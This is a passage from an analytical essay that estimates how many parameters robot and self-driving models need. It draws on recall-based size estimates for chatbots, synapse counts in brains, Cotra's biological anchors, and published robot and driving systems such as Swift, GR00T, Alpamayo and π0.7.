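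Li no longer deducts points for wrong answers, which removes both scoring choices so that neither can be adjusted towards a preferred result. This is sensible, but it favours models that guess over models that decline to answer. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which often declines, is 538 billion parameters with no penalty and 1.5 trillion with a two-point penalty. The same penalty lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses, from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

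Two of the paper's findings are more reliable than its estimates for individual closed models, because they come from open models whose sizes anyone can check. One is that recall correlates more closely with total parameters than with active ones. Among 41 open mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters explain 41%. This makes sense if the facts are spread across all the experts, including those inactive for a given token.

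Li also found no detectable improvement in how many facts models of a given size could recall, among 96 open models released between September 2023 and April 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that call for more reasoning, scores for models of a given size rose by about two percentage points a month. Developers have evidently learned to fit more reasoning ability, but not more facts, into the same number of parameters. A robot that folds laundry does not need obscure facts such as the founding dates of small towns. The total size of a frontier chatbot therefore probably overstates how many parameters a machine would need for comparable reasoning alone, though nobody has measured by how much.

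### How the estimates compare

A similar method uses famous texts instead of obscure facts. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tested how well models predict the next word in fragments of 37 widely copied works, including *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution. Almost every large model was trained on these texts, so differences in accuracy should mainly reflect how much a model can memorise. Nikolić calibrated the test on 19 dense open models and used it to estimate a minimum size for others.

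The estimated minimum was correct for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models in the study, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. One model with a trillion parameters had an estimated minimum of only 111 billion. A high minimum is therefore evidence that a model is large, but a model with a low minimum could be small or large.

The table compares these minimums with the sizes that Li's current formula gives for the same models.

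| Model | Score on Li's questions | Size from Li's formula | Minimum size from Nikolić |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.6% | 620 billion | not in the study |
| GPT-4o | 65.4% | 390 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 67.1% | 500 billion | 12 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% | 49 billion | 405 billion |
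| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion | 433 billion |

The estimates conflict most clearly for Claude Sonnet 4. Li's formula puts it at 49 billion parameters, with an interval that ends near 160 billion, but it predicted famous texts better than a dense model with 405 billion. Li's estimate is probably too low because Sonnet 4 refused to answer 85% of the questions in Li's fifth tier, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Li accepts that estimates for such cautious models are only lower bounds. The estimate of 500 billion for GPT-4.1 mini may instead be too high, because the model guesses 98 to 99% of the time when it does not know the answer to a hard question, and some of those guesses will be right. That size is also hard to believe for a model sold as the small version of GPT-4.1.

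GPT-4 offers a rough test of the recall method because it is the closed model with the most detailed leak. The formula gives about a third of the reported 1.8 trillion parameters, and the top of its interval, 2.0 trillion, is just above the reported figure. The estimate is compatible with the leak but does little to confirm it.

The recall estimate for GPT-4o is about twice Erdil's, which is within the error of both methods. The estimates of its size relative to GPT-4 are harder to reconcile, since speed and price suggest an eighth while recall suggests almost two-thirds. Noise could explain much of the gap, because the two models' scores are only three points apart. But OpenAI may also have cut the active parameters much more than the total, which would make the model faster and cheaper without losing many stored facts.

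Comparisons between models from one developer are probably more reliable than estimates of absolute size, since some of the errors cancel out. By Li's formula, GPT-5 has nearly three times as many parameters as GPT-4, and GPT-5.5 has seven to eight times as many as GPT-4. These ratios fit Erdil's forecast that models would grow again after the decline of 2023 and 2024.

The first version of Li's paper put Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion parameters, which seemed to support the unverified reports of 5 trillion for Claude Opus. The current formula gives 1.3 trillion, or 1.6 trillion if the model reasons before it answers, so the paper no longer gives those reports much support. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is now the better reason to keep the upper end of the range for frontier models near 5 trillion, although its interval allows for a model a third of that size or three times as large.

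## Estimates from brains and animals

Animals act in the physical world without help, and biologists can count the parts of their nervous systems. A honeybee finds flowers, lands on them in a breeze and flies home using about a million neurons, so a network of that size is enough for those tasks. Such counts don't establish a minimum, because engineers may find smaller solutions than evolution did. Engineers may also fail to find any solution at the size evolution used.

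Neurons are cells that send signals to each other across junctions called synapses. Each synapse has a strength, which determines how much a signal pushes the next neuron towards or away from firing. That strength is the closest thing in a brain to a parameter, so comparisons between brains and models usually count synapses.

### How large nervous systems are

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. The synapse figure is rougher because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

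Smaller brains are better known. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The honeybee has just under a million neurons and very roughly a billion synapses. The table compares these counts with the robot model and the leaked GPT-4 figure used earlier.

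| System | Neurons | Synapses or parameters | Compared with GPT-4's reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | about 7,000 connections | 260 million times smaller |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 50 million | 36,000 times smaller |
| Honeybee | about 1 million | about 1 billion | 1,800 times smaller |
| Dense robot model | | 7 billion | 260 times smaller |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 1 trillion | about half |
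| GPT-4, as leaked | | 1.8 trillion | |
| Human | about 86 billion | 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion | 56 to 560 times larger |

The robot model has 140 times as many parameters as a fruit fly has synapses, and about seven times as many as a honeybee has. If one synapse is equivalent to about one parameter, today's robot models are already large enough to do anything an insect does.

A model can have enough parameters and still be far from working, as the worm *C. elegans* shows. Carlsmith found that more than thirty years after biologists mapped the worm's wiring, nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real animal across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on such a simulation, told him that no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour. A wiring map shows which neurons connect but not the strengths of those connections, which correspond to trained parameters.

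### From brain computation to a parameter count

The best-known attempt to estimate a model size from the human brain came from a grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated how much computation would match the brain, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra then converted that figure into a number of parameters.

Carlsmith's main method was to count the signals passing through the brain's synapses. He assumed that 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses each pass on a signal 0.1 to 1 times per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. He thought the rates near 100 per second used in many earlier estimates were too high, partly because the brain's energy supply couldn't support them. One arithmetic operation per signal gives the bottom of his range, 10¹³ FLOP per second. The top, 10¹⁷, allows about a hundred operations per signal, in case synapses, firing decisions or learning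 require more computation.

Carlsmith checked this estimate against other methods, including one based on the brain's energy use. The brain uses about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy for each irreversible operation, so the brain can perform at most about 2 × 10²² of them per second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and put the chance that this requires more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on this. Published estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain run as high as 10⁴³ FLOP per second, for a simulation that tracks individual molecules.

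Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, was estimating the requirements of a "transformative" model, one able to speed up economic growth about tenfold. Her calculation runs as follows:

1. Start from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain and raise it tenfold, to 10¹⁶, on the view that artificial designs are less efficient than natural ones.
2. Estimate how many operations a network does per parameter each time it runs. For common designs this is 1 to 100.
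3. Estimate how many times per second it must run to keep up with a person. She chose 0.1 to 10, based on how often synapses pass on signals, how fast people speak and read, and human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds.
4. Divide the computation by the other two numbers.

The number of parameters is N = F / (f × p), where F is the computation per second, f the operations per parameter per run and p the runs per second. The lowest estimate is 10¹⁶ / (100 × 10) = 10¹³ parameters, and the highest is 10¹⁶ / (1 × 0.1) = 10¹⁷. Cotra expected researchers to aim for fewer parameters, since smaller models need less data, so she centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴. That is about 170 times GPT-4's reported total and 43,000 times that of the 7-billion-parameter robot model.

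The range of four orders of magnitude comes from steps 2 and 3 alone. Uncertainty about the brain's own computation widens it further.

Dewey (2021), in *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, used a similar calculation to estimate how many parameters a model would need to do anything a human brain can do in one second. He assumed 10 operations per parameter and roughly doubled the result, because a compute-optimal model has to be larger to match one trained until it stops improving. This gave a range from 2 × 10¹² parameters, about GPT-4's reported size, to 2 × 10¹⁶. Dewey meant the range as an upper bound and expected most tasks to need far fewer parameters, since any one task probably uses a small part of the brain.

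### Smaller figures in the same report

Cotra treated manual work separately from AI that could transform the economy, which a house-cleaning robot would not need to do. She listed repetitive but dexterous factory jobs, such as tying knots, gluing and folding, among the tasks that fairly ordinary training methods could automate. The model gets feedback soon after each attempt, which reduces the compute needed for training. She gave no parameter count for these jobs.

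She did give one for a model that learns new video games as fast as a person does. She assumed that it would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and suggested at least 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per second. Her formula for the number of practice rounds is 1,700 × N^0.8, and she took each round to last an hour:

3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

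(The printed version has 10¹¹ in the last bracket, but its answer is consistent with using 3 billion there.) The result is roughly the training compute that the leak attributes to GPT-4, for a model with a small fraction of the parameters. Most of that compute goes to about 65 billion hours of practice, compared with the 10,000 hours of robot data behind π0. On these assumptions, a machine that learns new skills quickly needs a modest network and an enormous amount of experience.

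Cotra also considered a hypothesis based on the human genome, which holds about 750 million bytes. Under this hypothesis, a transformative model would need only about that many parameters but would still use 10¹⁶ FLOP per second because it would reuse each parameter heavily. She gave most weight to the estimates based on ordinary neural networks. Still, the parameter counts in her report range from under 10⁹ to 10¹⁷, even though the human brain is the only brain it considers.

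### What happened to the forecast

Cotra combined her estimates with trends in spending, chip prices and software efficiency to predict when a transformative model would become affordable, and arrived at a date around 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved the date earlier, giving a 35% chance by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons, none of which involved a new estimate of the brain, were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility of training on tasks with quick feedback, and faster progress than she had expected.

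Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, considered the forecast's date no longer plausible. He mostly blamed its estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, based largely on one study of image recognition, but later data put the rate at about 200%. When John Crox, another analyst, put updated figures into a later version of the model, the predicted date moved to 2030. Alexander added that the anchors made little difference to the date because the extreme ones roughly cancelled out.

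So the forecast could be wrong by decades even if the brain anchor is right, and a correct date would not have confirmed the anchor. But faster algorithmic progress does affect the size estimate. Cotra's estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters assumed the methods of 2020. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold every year, it falls about 730-fold in six years. Compute-optimal training splits that saving roughly equally between parameters and data, so the parameter count would fall by the square root, about 27-fold, to 11 trillion. This calculation is crude, and it may not apply to every ability, since Li found that models have not come to store more facts per parameter. Still, it brings the central estimate within a factor of about two of the largest sizes claimed for current frontier models.

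The anchor's critics include Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. He doubted that any of the biological quantities had a known connection to what an artificial system needs, and he expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replied that no such methods had appeared by early 2026. His reply answers the prediction about new methods but not the doubt about the connection.

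Alexander later reported a narrower objection in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated how far artificial designs lag behind natural ones by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves and a computer chip with the brain. These comparisons suggested a gap of about 300-fold, give or take a factor of ten. A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, pointed out that most of them had little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. The tenfold increase in her first step is therefore closer to a guess than a measurement.

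### Moravec's paradox

All these estimates cover the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to think that most of it serves physical skill. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

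Moravec's explanation was that evolution has been refining sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent. He called reasoning the "thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it works only because older and much more powerful sensory and motor machinery supports it. Seeing a cup feels effortless because a large part of the brain does the work without our noticing.

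The paradox implies that a machine that perceives and moves should need a larger network than one that only reasons or writes. Generalist AI, a robotics company, uses this reasoning to interpret its own experiments on model size.

Moravec estimated that a computer would need 10⁹ calculations per second to do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gave such estimates less weight than the signal count because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Some recent models of retinal neurons also imply higher numbers.

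The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 80%. This is poor evidence that movement needs 80% of the brain's parameters. Most of the cerebellum's neurons are tiny cells with only about four inputs each, so its share of the brain's synapses is much smaller. A few people born without a cerebellum have also learned to walk and talk, though late and unsteadily.

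A more basic weakness of the argument is that a skill can be hard for machines without requiring a large network. In 1988 programmers wrote most software rules by hand, and nobody could write down the rules for recognising a cup. Training on data later removed that obstacle. If physical skills now lag behind language because robot data are scarce, the network that eventually learns them need not be large.

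### Reasons to raise the estimate

A synapse may do more than one parameter can. Its strength changes over seconds, days and years. Chemicals also spread between cells and alter whole groups of neurons, and the branches of a neuron may do their own calculations. The inventor Ray Kurzweil allowed a thousand calculations per signal for the branches alone.

Brain wiring is also sparse, so each connection carries more information. A neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses but tens of billions of possible partners. Specifying one partner out of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, more than the 8 or 16 bits many models use to store a parameter. In a dense layer, every unit connects to every unit in the layer before it, so its parameters specify only how strong each connection is. A dense network might therefore need many more parameters than a brain has synapses to represent the same circuit.

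Evolution also favored small brains, because every extra neuron requires food and adds weight. Dewey notes that this pressure could have produced more ability per neuron than ordinary training does. A model with the same ability would then have to be larger.

The small animals in the table are also weak evidence about human work. A bee copes with wind, predators and flowers it has never seen, which resembles operating in a bounded domain, but it does not load dishwashers or follow spoken instructions. Its billion synapses are therefore a poor guide to the size needed for open-ended work, which only the human brain has been proven to do.

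An estimate based on animal brains may be too low or too high for a robot, depending on the robot's body. Tendons absorb a stumble before the brain can react, and around 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer built legged machines that walked down gentle slopes with no computer. A robot with stiff limbs and little sense of touch leaves more work to its network than an animal's body leaves to its brain, but better mechanical design would reduce that work.

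### Reasons to lower it

The genome is too small to specify a brain synapse by synapse. It holds 6 billion bits (750 million bytes), which is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. Yet a foal stands within hours of birth, so some physical skill must come from compact instructions that the growing brain applies many times. Dewey took this to suggest that a model many orders of magnitude smaller than the brain might perform as well.

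This inherited structure lowers the parameter count but increases the training needed, because a robot's network usually has to learn from data what an animal inherits. Professional players of the video game Dota 2 train for a few years, whereas Cotra reports that OpenAI's system practised for the equivalent of 7,000 years.

Brains also have many synapses relative to their experience. By age 30, a person has lived about a billion seconds and has at least 100,000 synapses for each of them. Compute-optimal language models instead have about 20 training tokens for each parameter. An animal cannot get a thousand times more experience to make up for a smaller brain, but a developer can often buy more data to make up for a smaller model. A machine with plentiful data could therefore match a brain using far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, though robot developers may not have enough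 data to do this yet.

Finally, most synapses are idle at any moment. At Carlsmith's rates, only 1 to 10% of them pass on a signal in a tenth of a second, about the time of a very fast human reaction. That means 10¹² to 10¹⁴ synapses are in use, which is a fairer match for active parameters than the total number of synapses. This range is still 4 to 360 times GPT-4's reported 280 billion active parameters.

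### Why language models needed so few parameters

In 2020 the brain anchor fitted the evidence. GPT-3 had about 1/600 as many parameters as the lowest estimate of human synapses, and Cotra judged it much less useful than a person for virtually all language-based jobs. The anchor now fits much less well. Alexander wrote in 2026 that AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, were working through those that take hours and were close to those that take a day. Yet even 5 trillion parameters, the top of the range for frontier models, is only 1/20 of the lowest synapse estimate.

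One explanation is that language models do only part of what a brain does. They have no body to control, so the brain's extra synapses could be the ones that handle perception and movement. This is also what Moravec predicted. If it is right, a machine with human physical skill might need 10¹⁴ parameters or more.

Another possibility is that language models make up for their small size with more data. Cotra estimates that a person would need about 3,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. If so, robots could also work with small networks, but only after someone has collected or simulated a comparable amount of physical experience.

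Alternatively, one parameter may be equivalent to many synapses. If GPT-4 is generously counted as equal to a whole human brain, its reported size implies 56 to 560 synapses per parameter. At that ratio, a mouse's trillion synapses correspond to 2 to 18 billion parameters, a range that includes the 7-billion-parameter robot model. Nobody knows whether a ratio derived from text applies to movement.

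These explanations are compatible, and brain counts alone cannot show how much each contributes. But the explanations make the human synapse count a poor central estimate for a robot. It is more useful as a generous upper limit for open-ended work. Judging by insects, around a billion parameters or fewer are enough to steer a body through a changing world, if a parameter can do roughly the work of a synapse.

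## The size of the models that already drive cars and robots

Machines already at work are more direct evidence than brains, because their developers can count the parameters exactly. The published sizes range from about 21,000 parameters, for a racing drone's controller, to 34 billion, for a model that plans a car's path. As with brains, a size that works may be larger than necessary, and it may be enough only with the machine's particular sensors and with help from people and other software.

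### A racing drone

In drone racing, pilots steer small aircraft through a series of gates at more than 100 km an hour. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that races without a pilot. Swift raced three human champions over three laps of a seven-gate track. It won 15 of the 25 races, and its fastest time was half a second better than the best human time.

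Swift's controller takes in 31 numbers. Fifteen give the drone's position, velocity and orientation, twelve give the corners of the next gate, and four repeat the last command. Two layers of 128 units turn these into four outputs, the total thrust and three rates of rotation. Each unit has one parameter per input plus one more, so the first layer has 4,096 parameters, the second has 16,512 and the output layer has 516, for a total of 21,124. GPT-4's reported parameter count is about 85 million times larger.

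The controller can be this small because other software handles vision, positioning and motor control. A second network finds the gates in the camera image. Its published layer sizes imply about 35,000 parameters for the half that compresses the image, so the whole network probably has around 100,000. Conventional software compares those gates with a map of the track and combines the result with motion sensor readings to work out where the drone is. A standard flight controller then converts the network's commands into motor speeds. Swift's two networks together have about 400 times fewer parameters than a fruit fly has synapses, but Swift also relies on a map, which a fly doesn't have.

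The developers trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and gets a score for the results. Training ran for 100 million simulated steps and took 50 minutes on one workstation. That is about 4,700 steps per parameter, compared with about 20 tokens per parameter for a compute-optimal language model. Steps and tokens are different things, but a simulator can give a small network a lot of experience for very little money.

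Training in simulation alone was not enough. The team recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, measured how the drone's sensors and movements differed from the simulation, and trained the controller for another 20 million steps with those errors included. They then compared Swift in simulation with two other learned controllers and a conventional planner, none of which had the corrections. With realistic errors included in the test, Swift finished the track and none of the others completed a lap. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute Swift's success to the corrections.

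Swift is a clear example of a single-skill system. It has no information about its opponent's position, and four of its ten defeats came from collisions with the other drone. It never learned to recover from a crash, which the human pilots could do, and its gate detector may fail if the lighting changes. Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots* quotes an outside expert, Guido de Croon, who also names wind and less clearly defined gates as problems. A larger network might handle some of these problems, but Kaufmann and colleagues recommend more varied training to deal with changes in appearance.

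Swift also responds to what it senses in about 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots take about 220. Some of its success therefore comes from this speed, which is easier to achieve with a small network.

### Robots that learn one task at a time

Robots that handle boxes, clothes or phones use much larger networks. Generalist introduced its model GEN-1 in April 2026. The company first trained it without robot data, on more than half a million hours of recordings from people who wore low-cost sensors during everyday activities. GEN-1 then needed about an hour of robot data for each new task.

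Generalist published success rates for three tasks. It compared GEN-1 with its predecessor, GEN-0, and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining.

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The company claims that GEN-1 raises average success from 64% to 99%, which matches the average of these three tasks. The company acknowledges that GEN-1 falls short of 99% on some other tasks.

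If the two versions of GEN-0 are the same size, pretraining alone raised the average from 19% to 64%. GEN-1, which averaged 99%, had more data, more training compute, better algorithms and practice through reinforcement learning, and it may also be larger. Generalist did not give a parameter count when it announced GEN-1, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the further gain came from size.

The long runs are more impressive than the percentages. Without human intervention, GEN-1 folded 200 boxes in a row and packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. A robot with a 99% chance of success on each attempt would fold 200 boxes without a failure only 13% of the time, and would almost never pack 1,800 blocks without one. Either GEN-1 is much more reliable than 99% at packing blocks, or it made mistakes and corrected them itself. Either ability would be useful in a factory. However, Generalist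 chose the tasks and ran the tests itself.

NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7, a model for humanoid robots that anyone can download. It has 3 billion parameters, 2 billion of them in the backbone. Its training data included 20,854 hours of video filmed from the point of view of people at work. According to NVIDIA's guide for developers, the model can run on a Jetson Thor computer on board the robot.

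NVIDIA validated GR00T N1.7 on three types of robot, but its announcement contains no success rates. The model's reliability is therefore uncertain, although its size is known; the reverse is true of GEN-1. Developers also adapt GR00T N1.7 to particular jobs, so the version on a robot may have only one skill despite the original's broad training. *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1*, for example, makes one type of humanoid pick up an apple and put it down.

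GR00T has 3 billion parameters, about 140,000 times as many as Swift's controller. It is larger partly because it has to recognise objects in camera images and follow written instructions, while Swift's controller receives 31 clean numbers about a track it was trained on. It is also larger because one copy has to serve as the starting point for many robots and tasks. A factory that only folds one kind of box might manage with a far smaller network, if it could collect enough examples to train one from scratch.

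### Driverless cars

Driving in mapped cities is the bounded domain where autonomous machines have operated the most. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, but they rely on more than their neural networks. They also use detailed maps and lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances so the software does not have to infer them from images. Remote staff can advise a car in a confusing situation. Companies rarely publish how often this happens, so it is hard to tell how much of the safety record is due to the software in the car.

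Waymo, Tesla and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, do not appear to have published parameter counts for the networks in their cars, so forecasters have had to guess even the order of magnitude. One guess for Tesla starts from a 2019 claim that its network had five times as many parameters as Inception, an image-recognition network from Google. One version of Inception has 23.9 million parameters, which would put Tesla's network at about 119 million. The claim had no clear source and did not specify the version of Inception, and Tesla has replaced its software many times since 2019.

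If the guess is roughly right, Tesla was trying to drive cars with about twice as many parameters as a fruit fly has synapses, and an eighth as many as a honeybee has. Some observers wondered whether driverless cars were taking so long because their networks were too small, and whether networks a thousand times larger would suddenly work much better. Others blamed poor cameras or too few examples of rare situations, such as a firefighter waving traffic past a burning car.

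Nvidia's Alpamayo models allow a partial test of the first idea, because their sizes and scores are public. Alpamayo is a family of VLAs for driving. NVIDIA (2026) gives the first two versions, Alpamayo 1 Nano and 1.5 Nano, as 10 billion parameters each, or about 80 times the Tesla guess. The newest, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion. All three work in the same way:

1. The backbone takes in video from several cameras, the car's recent movements and, optionally, a written instruction.
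2. It writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross.
3. The action head uses the backbone's internal results to plan a path of 64 points, covering the next 6.4 seconds.

| | Alpamayo 1 Nano | Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 10 billion | 34 billion |
| Driving video used in training | 80,000 hours | 80,000 hours | about 115,000 hours |
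| Driving score in simulation (higher is better) | 0.73 | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |
| Average error of the planned path (lower is better) | 1.22 m | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| Score for reasoning about unusual scenes (higher is better) | not given | 0.414 | 0.433 |

The largest improvement came between the first two versions, when the simulation score nearly doubled while the parameter count stayed at 10 billion. For the second version, Nvidia switched to a newer backbone of the same size and added reinforcement learning. The later increase to 34 billion parameters raised the score by only 0.13, which is within the stated margins of error, and barely changed the error of the planned path.

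This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Alpamayo 2 Super also has a different backbone, more cameras and extra abilities such as labelling video. It may also have had too little training data, since its parameter count more than tripled while its driving video grew by less than half. For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing parameters and training data in proportion. All the scores come from Nvidia's own tests. Still, they show no sudden, large improvement in driving beyond 10 billion parameters.

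Larger models may have more of an advantage in understanding strange situations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general chatbot with no special training for driving, scored 0.502 on the reasoning test, well above both Alpamayo models. Li estimates, with a wide margin of error, that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, about 140 times as many as Alpamayo 2 Super. But the test measures how well a model reasons about a driving scene in words, not how well it steers, and GPT-5.5 could not replace Alpamayo's action head.

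The reasoning step does seem to help with driving itself. In Nvidia's paper on the first Alpamayo model, the reasoning model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path, and it had 35% fewer close encounters with other road users in simulation. This is a reason to give a car a language backbone, even if most of the information in the backbone has nothing to do with traffic.

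The published Alpamayo models are teacher models that run in data centres. Developers distil them into smaller student models that fit in customers' cars. At two bytes per parameter, Alpamayo 2 Super takes up 68 gigabytes, more than the 64 gigabytes of memory in the computer that Nvidia sells for cars. Nvidia expects the first production cars with student models in late 2026 or early 2027. It has not said how large those models will be, and they have no record on public roads yet.

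A 10-billion-parameter model can still run fast enough to drive a car. *Training Cars to Reason* reports that the first Alpamayo model, with 8.2 billion parameters in the backbone and 2.3 billion in the action head, needs 99 milliseconds to produce a plan on a powerful workstation graphics card. Nvidia also reports successful tests on city streets with the model running at that speed. These tests show that the model can control a car in traffic, but it takes millions of kilometres of driving to measure whether it is safe enough to do so without supervision.

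Teacher models also make it harder to interpret the size of a student. If a driving network with a billion parameters works well, that may be only because a model thirty times larger labelled its training data and supplied examples of how to handle rare cases. A billion parameters would then be enough to drive but perhaps not enough to learn driving from raw video. The student's size is the relevant figure for what the car has to carry, and the teacher's for how large a model developers have to build.

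### Towards open-ended work

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 generalizes further beyond its training than the other robot models here. It has about 5 billion parameters, with 4 billion in the backbone and 860 million in the action head (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). The action head starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into 50 movements, enough for one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements and then runs the model again.

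Two other models can guide π0.7. One has the same design and chooses the next step, such as opening the fridge door. The other is a world model that generates an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which helps when words are too vague to specify a grip or a neat fold. It generates a new image whenever the step changes, and at least every four seconds. Physical Intelligence built the world model from BAGEL, an image model with 14 billion parameters.

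The size of π0.7 therefore depends on which of its models are counted. The model that moves the arms has 5 billion parameters. Epoch AI's counting rule would include all three models, for a total of about 5 + 5 + 14 = 24 billion. GPT-4's reported total is 75 times as large as that, and its reported active count is about 12 times as large.

On tasks from its training data, such as making espresso and folding laundry, π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time and performs about as well as earlier models that the company had tuned for each task separately. On unfamiliar tasks, or familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them, it succeeds 60 to 80% of the time. That is remarkable for a robot with no practice, but far from enough for a household. At 70% per task, a robot given five unfamiliar chores a day would complete all of them on only about one day in six.

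A larger network would not necessarily fix this. In one test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although it had practiced folding only with smaller, lighter ones. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ai and colleagues also asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold shirts by steering the same arms remotely, which none of them had done before, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time. People have at least 20,000 times as many synapses as π0.7 has parameters, yet the operators failed about as often. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from the arms, the remote controls or the lack of practice, and more parameters would do little about the first two.

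Some of the results on unfamiliar tasks also depended on human help. When Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a single instruction was not enough, and a person had to talk the robot through the task with commands such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The team then used those commands to train the model that chooses the next step, after which the robot did about as well without a coach. Coaching takes much less work than recording demonstrations, but it is still more instruction than a person would normally need.

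How Physical Intelligence used its data also affected performance at a fixed model size. The team trained eight versions of π0.7 to fold laundry, using between 30% and 100% of the recordings. Four of the versions also received labels describing the speed and quality of each recording. With the labels, performance kept improving as the team added lower-quality data, whereas it sometimes got worse without them. Two networks with 5 billion parameters can therefore have quite different abilities even when they learn from the same recordings.

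An earlier model, π0.6, has had some commercial use. It controlled a laundry robot that worked autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), which attributes the figure to a co-founder of the company. In an eight-hour shift, the other 8% would be about 38 minutes of human help. One person could perhaps supervise several such robots, but would have to stay available to help them.

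GEN-1's successor, GEN-1.5, may need less preparation for each task. According to Generalist's *Research Posts*, it can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. If that works for a wide range of tasks, it would move Generalist's robots from single skills towards open-ended work. The company's short description gives neither a parameter count nor a success rate, so it doesn't show how reliably GEN-1.5 performs the tasks it learns.

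The companies ran nearly all of these tests themselves, on tasks they chose. Outsiders can download GR00T and Alpamayo and repeat the experiments, but GEN-1 is available only to selected partners. Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to other companies in October 2026, which should make independent tests easier. Those models can run in the cloud, so they no longer have to fit on a computer inside the robot.

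### Sizes and records compared

| System | Total parameters | Source of the size | Where it runs | What it does | How reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | 21,000 in the controller, perhaps 100,000 more for vision | calculated from layer sizes in Kaufmann and colleagues | on the drone | races on one mapped track | won 15 of 25 races |
| GEN-1 | not published | none | not stated | folds boxes, packs phones and services vacuum cleaners | 99% on three tasks |
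| GR00T N1.7 | 3 billion | NVIDIA | on the robot | handles objects after adaptation to a task | no success rate published |
| Tesla's network around 2019 | 119 million | outside guess | in the car | driver assistance | not comparable |
| Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | 10 billion | NVIDIA | in data centres | plans a car's path | 1.37 in simulation |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | NVIDIA | in data centres | plans paths and labels video | 1.50 in simulation |
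| Alpamayo student models | not published | none | in the car | planned for production cars | no record yet |
| π0.7 | 5 billion, or about 24 billion with its helper models | Ai and colleagues; the larger figure is a sum | not stated | household tasks, some of them unfamiliar | often above 90% on familiar tasks, 60 to 80% on unfamiliar ones |

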